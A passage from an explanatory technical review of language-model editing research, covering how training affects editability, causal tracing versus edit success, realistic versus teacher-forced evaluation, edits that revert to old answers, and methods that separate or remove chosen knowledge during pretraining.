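More specialised networks also refused the wrong task less often across a wide range of training settings. The correlation was −0.70 in two-layer networks, where specialisation accounted for about half of the variation, but only −0.21 in four-layer ones, where it accounted for 4 per cent. The calculation pooled all the training schedules, so other differences between the schedules may explain some of the correlation. However, some evenly trained networks happened to specialise, and these also showed less spillover.

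The main comparison includes only networks that had learned both tasks, which were all 100 in one group but only 22 in the other. Those 22 may not be typical of evenly trained networks. The networks were also tiny, with a vocabulary of 53 symbols, and Bruijns and colleagues say it is unclear how far the effect extends to larger models. They didn't test MEND or ReFT, and refusing a whole task is a much broader change than correcting one fact.

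### Rules in a synthetic language

The second experiment by Bruijns and colleagues used one-sentence profiles, each giving five details about a person, such as a name, a home city, a language, a pet and a favourite drink. Five rules restricted which details could appear together. For example, anyone named Alice had to be a builder. The training data included sentences that broke these rules.

The researchers trained 20 four-layer transformers on each of two schedules. In one, 40 per cent of the sentences broke a rule throughout training. In the other, the share rose from 5 to 80 per cent but also averaged 40 per cent. They then fine-tuned all the models on sentences that broke no rules.

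Afterwards, both groups of models wrote almost no rule-breaking sentences when generating text freely. A difference appeared only with prompts that triggered a particular rule, such as a profile of Alice that stopped just before her job. On these prompts, the models trained on the constant mixture gave rule-breaking answers a higher probability than the other group did.

A reversed schedule, in which the share of rule-breaking sentences fell from 80 to 5 per cent, separates the effect of early data from that of recent data. Just before fine-tuning, models trained on this schedule broke fewer rules than those on the rising schedule, but fine-tuning improved them less. They ended up about as poor as models trained on 80 per cent rule-breaking sentences throughout, while models on the rising schedule did about as well as those trained on 5 per cent throughout. So the order mattered here, whereas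 in the copying experiment either task could come first.

Models on the rising schedule also depended more on first-layer attention to the word that triggered the rule. Blocking this attention increased rule-breaking more in these models than in models trained on the constant mixture. Concentrating the rule in one layer seems to have made it easier both to reinforce through fine-tuning and to disrupt.

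### How often a fact appears in training

In real pretraining data, the timing of each fact is unplanned, and some facts appear far more often than others. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia. They labelled where the text mentions each person, place or other entity, so they could count how often the subject and answer of a fact appeared together in training.

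They tested whether stating a new fact in the prompt would change the model's answer. For example, they gave it "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and counted the edit as successful if the model answered "Rome". They used only questions that at least one saved version of the model had answered correctly, and paired each with up to 50 false answers.

At the first checkpoint, editing success ranged from 58 to 78 per cent. It later fell for facts whose subject and original answer often appeared together. For weaker associations, success also fell after the first pass through the data, but partly recovered in the middle of training before falling again. Edits were also less likely to succeed when the false answer often appeared with the subject in training, which is surprising because a familiar pairing might seem easier to introduce.

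Facts were easier to change if the model had switched between right and wrong answers about them during training. This switching may be a sign that the model holds those facts weakly, but it doesn't show where or how the model stores them.

These experiments test neither weight edits nor ReFT, because they leave the model's weights unchanged and use no learned intervention. The model only has to follow the prompt instead of what it learned in training, and an early checkpoint may do this easily because it has learned little that conflicts with the prompt. Springer and colleagues found that longer training made models more sensitive to weight changes. The same model could nevertheless become less likely to follow a prompt that contradicts its training.

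*On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024), which applied ROME and MEMIT to CounterFact, provides some evidence that weight edits to popular facts hold up less well when the prompt is reworded. Using three measures of popularity, performance on these facts was about 14, 21 and 9 per cent below average for ROME and 11, 13 and 7 per cent below for MEMIT. The paper also found that the facts in editing benchmarks are less popular than those in ordinary question-answering datasets, so benchmark scores may overstate how well these methods would work on the facts users ask about most.

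One possible reason is that a popular fact appears in many wordings, and the model may use different parts of the network for them, as in the redundancy explanation for dropout. But a simpler reason is that the old answer starts with a larger probability lead over the new one, so an edit of the same strength may not make the new answer the more likely one on a reworded prompt. Comparing facts by popularity doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

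What a model already knows complicates comparisons between edits to rare and popular facts. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025) found that, before editing, Llama 2 was 16.86 per cent less accurate on rare biomedical facts than on popular ones. An edit to a rare fact may often add something the model never knew, while an edit to a popular fact has to replace an answer the model has already learned.

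### A model built from word senses

An architecture can also make some changes easier by giving them an obvious place in the network. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, edited a Backpack, a language model that represents each vocabulary item with 16 separate vectors, called sense vectors. To predict the next token, it computes

h = Σⱼ Σₖ αⱼₖ cₖ(xⱼ)

p(next token) = softmax(Eh)

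Here cₖ(xⱼ) is the k-th sense vector of the j-th token in the text, and E turns the sum into a score for every possible next token. A transformer computes the weights α from the whole text, but the sense vectors are the same in every context.

Sense finetuning selects about ten sense vectors that matter more for the edit example than for ordinary text, then trains only those. For the example "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", it changed senses of the fragment "aur" in "Nauru". The weights α stay the same, so the effect on any sentence is easy to calculate. Suppose training raises one sense vector's score for "Yaren" by 5. The final score then rises by 3 in a sentence about Nauru's capital that gives this sense a weight of 0.6, but by only 0.1 in a sentence about Nauru's climate that gives it a weight of 0.02. However, a sentence about another town in Nauru might also give the sense a high weight,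 and the edit would then favour "Yaren" there too.

Hewitt and colleagues gave each method one simple example per correction, then tested the method on more natural text. Six datasets covered capitals, chief executives, recently prominent people and things, stereotypes, pronouns for different jobs, and the grammar of rare verbs. For capitals, an edit counted as successful if the model gave the right name a probability of at least 20 per cent. The researchers also limited how much the edits could raise the model's loss on general text.

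They then transferred the Backpack's edits to GPT-J, a model 35 times larger, without changing GPT-J's weights. For each possible next token, they added the change in the Backpack's log-probability to GPT-J's own:

log p′(GPT-J) = log p(GPT-J) + β[log p′(Backpack) − log p(Backpack)] + constant

The prime marks probabilities after editing, β sets the strength of the transfer, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The table shows the average rise in success rate, in percentage points.

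| Permitted rise in loss | Backpack: full fine-tuning | Backpack: LoRA | Backpack: sense finetuning | GPT-J: full fine-tuning | GPT-J: LoRA | GPT-J with the Backpack's changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.001% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

Under the strictest limit, the Backpack's changes improved GPT-J by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for the best method that edited GPT-J directly. With looser limits, direct editing did better. Sense finetuning also affected related sentences that should have stayed the same, although this side effect almost disappeared under the strictest limit.

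The advantage was smaller for facts. Under the strictest limit, the transfer improved GPT-J by 4.2 points on capitals and 2.0 on chief executives, compared with 11.9 on verb grammar. Under the middle limit, LoRA improved it by 16.6 points on chief executives, while the transfer improved it by only 1.0. This may be because grammar and pronoun choice depend more on individual words, which is the level at which a Backpack can change its predictions.

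Hewitt and colleagues recommend designing models with components that match the corrections people will want to make. Their results support this for small changes with very little side effect, but they don't isolate the effect of architecture, because the Backpack columns compare editing methods on one model, with no matching transformer trained on the same data. The information given to the method also matters. On the transformer Pythia-6.9B, marking the subject in the edit example raised MEMIT's improvement on capitals from 2.7 to 21.0 points under the middle limit.

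### Training that keeps chosen content apart

Editable Neural Networks trained a model to respond well to later edits without giving particular content its own place. More recent methods do assign content to particular weights, usually so that a developer can remove dangerous knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. Training treated the articles in three ways:

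- articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights;
- a tenth of the other articles trained the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so it learned to work without them;
- the remaining articles updated all the weights as usual.

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. To test how well this had removed the knowledge, they fine-tuned the model on biology again. It took 350 steps to match the performance of a normally trained model, as did a model trained without articles on biology and related subjects. A model that had undergone RMU, a method for removing knowledge after training, took only 50 steps. With the separation, training needed about 5 to 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance.

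The method also works when some labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on English and Spanish and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The weights not reserved for Spanish learned only as much Spanish from these tokens as ordinary training would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent as many. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in Spanish, the unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated those weights too.

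Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. For each restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, they added to every layer a small MLP module that a developer can switch on or off. They scored each model by the share of normal training needed to reach the same loss on a subject, so a lower score means better removal. With half the data labelled, their method scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for a model trained without the labelled data. They don't know whether the separation would survive later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions.

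Both methods require pretraining a new model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead started from existing mixture-of-experts models. Each MLP layer in these models contains many small networks (experts), and a router selects a few for each token. They added new experts, trained only the new experts on hazardous text and the original ones on general text, then deleted the new experts. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology knowledge by 48.4 percentage points, while general knowledge accuracy changed by less than 3 points. After further fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, accuracy on the hazardous test rose from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent. With the best older removal method, it rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent.

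The separation was incomplete because some of the knowledge remained in the old experts and in the layers that all tokens share. Jin and colleagues used a light version of RMU to remove it, so the final result was due to both RMU and moving the knowledge.

These methods remove whole subjects rather than correct single facts. A developer could restrict a MEND edit to a virology module so that it had no effect when the module was off. With the module on, the edit could still change other answers about virology, because those facts share the module's weights. None of the three studies tested MEND or ReFT, so they don't show whether separated content is easier to correct.

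### Keeping facts outside the weights

For single facts, a more direct approach is to keep them out of the weights. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) trained models to look up facts in a database and excluded those facts from the loss when they appeared in the training text, so training does little to make the model memorise them. Correcting or deleting a fact then means changing a database entry. According to *Co-LMLM* (2026), which proposes a more flexible database, the original design can store only facts that fit a subject–relation–object form, and small differences in the wording of a query can make the lookup fail.

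Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether the facts were absent from the weights. They deleted each fact from the database, including versions under other names, and asked the model about it with the database on and off. With the database off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11 per cent of 12,228 tests.

When the model used the original database, it still gave 0.7 per cent of the deleted answers. With databases that the researchers built, it gave 3.7 per cent when each fact had one entry, and 13.6 per cent when they added other entries that led to the same answer. For example, after they deleted the entry for a country's capital, the model might still find the city listed as the seat of government. A correction therefore also has to cover related entries.

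The 0.11 per cent figure is direct evidence of separation, but it may understate what the weights contain. These models learned to answer by looking facts up, so without the database they may fail to produce facts that are stored in their weights. Fine-tuning them to answer without lookups, then testing them on facts left out of that fine-tuning, would show whether the weights contain such facts.

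## What edit success shows about where knowledge is stored

The redundancy explanation for the dropout result relies on the common inference that a model stores an easily edited fact in one place and has spread out or copied a fact that is hard to edit. Researchers also reason in the other direction when they find where a model stores a fact and then edit there. Both arguments assume that storage and editing are linked, but the most direct tests have found very little connection between them.

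### Causal tracing

Causal tracing compares three kinds of run to estimate which hidden representations carry a fact while a model processes a prompt. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022 and used it to choose the layer that ROME edits.

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the program saves the hidden representations at every token and layer.
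2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. In a restored run, the model processes the noisy prompt again, but the program replaces one representation with its clean version. The later layers then run as usual.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

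effect = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 for the Space Needle prompt in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring a representation raised the corrupted-run probability to 0.4, the effect would be 0.399/0.922, or 0.43. Repeating this restoration for every token and layer gives a map of where the information is. Since one layer contributes little, researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together, which makes the map less precise.

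### Editing where the fact seems to be

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. They used ROME to edit 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already answered correctly, editing each fact at nine layers. For every fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the edit's success. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.51 counts as 0.5.

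At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on facts with larger tracing effects there. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent, and the two together explained 94.8 per cent. For many facts the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 achieved 99 per cent of the possible rise on average.

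The 94.7 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because most of the variation probably comes from failures at the last layer. ROME averaged above 96 per cent at every other layer, so there was little variation for tracing results to predict there.

However, the result also held for tasks where success varied more. Hase and colleagues tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the answer it had given to the noisy prompt. They also trained the model to give the true answer despite the noise, which is almost the same task as causal tracing. Across these tasks and four editing methods, layer and tracing effect together explained at most 3.2 per cent more of the variance in success than layer alone. The conclusion also held when they changed the model, dataset or success measure, though neither model had more than 6 billion parameters.

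A successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer stores the fact. As a rough illustration, suppose edits succeed 99 per cent of the time in a layer that stores the fact and 96 per cent of the time in one that doesn't. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, a success raises the probability that the layer stores the fact from 50 to only about 51 per cent.

### Why editing works in so many places

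Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows where a representation carries information about the answer, whereas an edit only has to change the answer. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a change in one layer can override what others contribute. Their hypothesis is that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with a behaviour, truthfulness. An earlier method had selected 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model because a simple classifier could use their outputs to tell true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made the model more truthful, while adding one to 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect. This difference looks like good evidence that the chosen heads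 encode truthfulness.

Once Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both did nearly as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of all the attention layers. Five of the 24 heads they tried individually worked just as well, and the classifier had rated none of the five highly. The first comparison had therefore measured how well a particular kind of edit suited each location.

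*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) is the closest test of the original inference. Masked diffusion models start with a fully masked answer and fill in its tokens over several steps, in any order. The paper compares them with autoregressive models of the same size and depth. Causal tracing found the most important MLP layers in much the same place in both kinds of model, but the effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both predicted with equal confidence. MEMIT worked about equally well in both for one-token answers, whereas the diffusion models should have been harder to edit if distributed storage made editing harder.

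Edits to the diffusion models failed much more often with longer answers, but for a different reason. The program had optimised each edit with the whole answer masked, whereas the model also works with partly completed answers when it generates text. Including partly completed answers in the optimisation restored much of the lost success. Without this check, the failures could easily have been mistaken for evidence of distributed storage.

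Tracing also has weaknesses as a measure of storage. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced formulas and verbal descriptions of rules to layers 2–4 of GPT-J, but specific instances of the rules to layers 13–15. Either the model uses different layers for different wordings, or tracing reflects both how the model processes a sentence and where it stores the fact.

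Later results on whether tracing helps choose which layers to edit are mixed. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work in which the choice of layer again predicted success better than tracing did, and proposes using gradients to choose the layer instead. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that a trained editor network for a multimodal model had 95.2 per cent success on edit prompts when it edited layers chosen by tracing and 94.8 per cent when it edited the last three layers. But in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), layers and word positions with larger tracing effects did give better edits. Tracing can therefore help find a good place to edit in some models, but this has to be checked for each model.

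### When a high score is not a successful edit

The inference also assumes that edit success measures what a user would call success. Many benchmarks use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer before it predicts each new one. Suppose the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and each name is one token. A model that would begin its own answer with "Albert" gets the first token wrong. The benchmark then supplies "Wilhelm", and after that "Wilhelm Conrad", so the model may still predict the other two names and score 2/3. The test also ends after the last token of the target, so it ignores anything the model would have added.

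Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this kind of scoring with ordinary question answering. They took questions that each model had got wrong and made single edits to correct the answers. In the realistic test, the model received an instruction followed by the question and wrote its own answer until it stopped, and another language model judged the result. The table gives the benchmark score for success on the edited questions, followed by the realistic score.

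| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 1.00 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 0.56 | 1.00 → 0.56 |
| MEND | 0.94 → 0.33 | 0.90 → 0.54 | not tested |
| ROME | 0.96 → 0.59 | 0.85 → 0.56 | 0.99 → 0.69 |
| MEMIT | 0.93 → 0.55 | 0.85 → 0.56 | 0.97 → 0.65 |
| GRACE | 0.98 → 0.01 | 0.99 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.02 |
| WISE | 1.00 → 0.22 | 0.98 → 0.02 | 0.91 → 0.12 |

The average score fell from 0.96 to 0.39. In separate tests on Llama-3-8b, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score from 0.93 to 0.85, while letting generation run until the model ended it lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.56. The change in stopping rule also lowered the scores of fine-tuning, MEMIT and WISE more than removing teacher forcing did. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

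The choice of scoring matters even more when researchers compare models, as the dropout study did. On zsRE, MEND's benchmark scores were almost equal for Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7b, at 0.97 and 0.98, but its realistic scores were 0.29 and 0.72. Fine-tuning gave the opposite order, with 0.56 for Llama and 0.44 for Mistral. An explanation based only on where knowledge is stored would have to account for Mistral being easier to edit than Llama with MEND but harder with fine-tuning. The differences are at least as likely to come from how readily each model stops after answering.

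An edited model can also score highly while ignoring the meaning of the prompt. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), models edited to say that Danielle Darrieux's mother language was English also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The edit seems to have associated her name with the word "English" instead of changing what the model represents about her. Standard tests miss this because they rarely include negated prompts.

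### Old answers that come back

An edit that passes the usual tests may still leave the old fact in the model. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes first. In the tests, this text was an encyclopedia summary about the old answer, repetitions of the old answer, or a question suggesting that the old answer was still true. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as percentages. The locality scores come from the tests with the encyclopedia summary.

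| Method | Locality | Old answer after a summary | Old answer after repetition | Old answer after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 48 | 35 | 34 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning | 52 | 49 | 31 | 29 |
| ROME | 85 | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 86 | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| AlphaEdit | 89 | 73 | 68 | 35 |
| PMET | 90 | 70 | 67 | 39 |

All six methods succeeded on at least 94 per cent of the edit prompts. AlphaEdit and PMET, two of the more recent ones, returned to the old answer in over 70 per cent of cases when the prompt included a summary. These reversion rates overstate how often ordinary edits fail, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that already met their definition of a superficial edit. The summary also names the old answer, so the model may sometimes copy it from the prompt.

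Copying is probably only part of the explanation. Xie and colleagues found that in the edited models, the added text weakened the new answer's signal at the subject in earlier layers. Some attention heads in later layers then brought information about the old answer to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. ROME and MEMIT edit MLP layers and leave those heads unchanged, so an edit can succeed while another part of the network still supports the old answer.

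With summaries and repetition, the old answer tended to return most often after edits by the methods that best preserved unrelated answers. A narrow edit may leave more of the old fact intact than a broad one, which also removes other knowledge. So even if the old answer rarely returned, that wouldn't show that the edit had targeted the one place where the model stored the fact.

### The same facts with three editors

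These questions are hard to settle with real models, because nobody knows exactly which facts the models learned or how those facts depend on each other. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, avoided this problem by training a 31-million-parameter transformer on artificial facts about 120,000 invented subjects. Each subject had six attributes, and each attribute had 400 possible values. The model learned about 95 per cent of the facts. The researchers then edited it with full fine-tuning, low-rank fine-tuning and ROME.

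Fine-tuning only the MLP layer or only the attention layer of one of the six blocks was enough to change a single fact, and a rank-32 update succeeded as well as a full one. ROME failed about 5 per cent of the time and had to edit the first block. Causal tracing also pointed to the first block, at the subject token. If Iofinova and Alistarh had used only ROME, the tracing and editing results would have seemed to confirm each other. But fine-tuning preserved the rest of the model best when applied elsewhere, especially to the last block when they changed ten facts. The model was the same throughout, so the difference came from the editing methods.

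The rank of an edit was no better as a guide to how a fact is stored. Full fine-tuning on one fact changed each weight matrix in fewer than 40 important directions out of 256. Restricting larger edits to fewer blocks reduced this number, in some cases to a tenth, and the edits could still succeed. Many different weight changes produce the same new answer, so the rank of the change that training finds doesn't show how much of the network stored the old answer.

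Iofinova and Alistarh also trained a model in which the first two attributes always had matching values. ROME changed the first attribute every time but the second only 90 per cent of the time. When full fine-tuning made the model give every subject the same value for the first attribute, the second barely changed, so anyone could still work out the erased values from it.

A third model learned chains of facts, such as where a person works, where that company is and where the person therefore lives. Editing the first fact almost never changed the last, probably because the model had memorised the last fact separately instead of working it out from the other two. The edit result is informative here because a measurement made without any editing supports the same conclusion. The model could learn only about 80,000 subjects instead of 120,000, but the extra facts should have taken up very little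 room if it had worked out the last one from the others.

### Sharp and broad tracing peaks

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, traced facts in three instruction-tuned models and edited the layers that tracing selected, so their data can be used to compare tracing with editing across model families. They describe storage as most concentrated in Qwen3-8B and most widely distributed in OLMo-2-7B. The table shows edit success after 1,000 edits, made all at once with MEMIT or one at a time with AlphaEdit.

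| Model | Largest tracing effect | MEMIT: edit prompts | MEMIT: paraphrases | AlphaEdit: edit prompts | AlphaEdit: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.11, layer 14 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34, layer 4 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.31, layer 12 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

The AlphaEdit results fit the idea that concentrated facts are easier to edit, since Qwen did best by a wide margin. The MEMIT results don't fit it, because Llama matched Qwen on the edit prompts and did much better on paraphrases, although its largest tracing effect was about as small as OLMo's. The models also differ in training data, number of layers and general ability, and the scores come from teacher-forced tests.

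Qwen's peak is also higher, but not narrower. Its tenth-ranked layer had 63 per cent of the peak effect, compared with 57 per cent for OLMo and 28 per cent for Llama, so by this measure Llama's facts are the most concentrated. An effect above 1 means that the right answer was more probable in the restored run than in the clean run, and a few facts with low starting probabilities can produce very large values. If the probability is 0.03 in the clean run, 0.01 with noise and 0.06 after restoration, the effect is 2.5. Such cases could have affected Qwen's average, because Kwon and colleagues traced 100 prompts per model and only 41 were usable for Qwen.

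Training after pretraining also seems to shift which layer has the largest effect, from layer 8 in Qwen's base model to layer 14 in the instruction-tuned version. Tracing a finished chatbot may therefore not show where pretraining stored its facts.

### What single neurons do

Some neurons respond mainly to a single concept, which is compatible with both localised and distributed storage of facts. Identifying the concept a neuron responds to does not establish where any particular fact is stored. A neuron that responds only to capital cities could help with hundreds of facts, and the fact that Paris is the capital of France could depend on many neurons that each respond to a single concept.

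### When edit success would be evidence

Researchers would have to compare models of equal quality to learn about pretraining from edit success, as in the experiment proposed for dropout. The models should also be equally good at stopping after an answer, because the stopping rule greatly affected the realistic scores.

Researchers would also need to measure storage without using the edits. Causal tracing alone is too unstable for this, so they should check its results across several wordings and combine it with a direct measure of redundancy. Bruijns and colleagues nearly met this condition, because they measured how much two tasks shared components before fine-tuning the networks.

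The result should then hold for more than one editor, with each using the layers that suit it best. If a model is easier to edit with only one method, the cause may be how that method fits the model. An editor's settings can also change the result, even when the pretrained model is the same. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen3-8B, Kwon and colleagues measured 10.9 per cent accuracy on school mathematics when they used Wikipedia text to choose what the editor should protect, and 79.9 per cent when they used text the model had generated.

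Researchers also need to report locality alongside success, including on closely related facts, and test whether the old answer returns. If several editors worked better on models whose facts were more concentrated by a separate measure, and the models were equal in quality and locality, edit success would be evidence about how pretraining arranged those facts.
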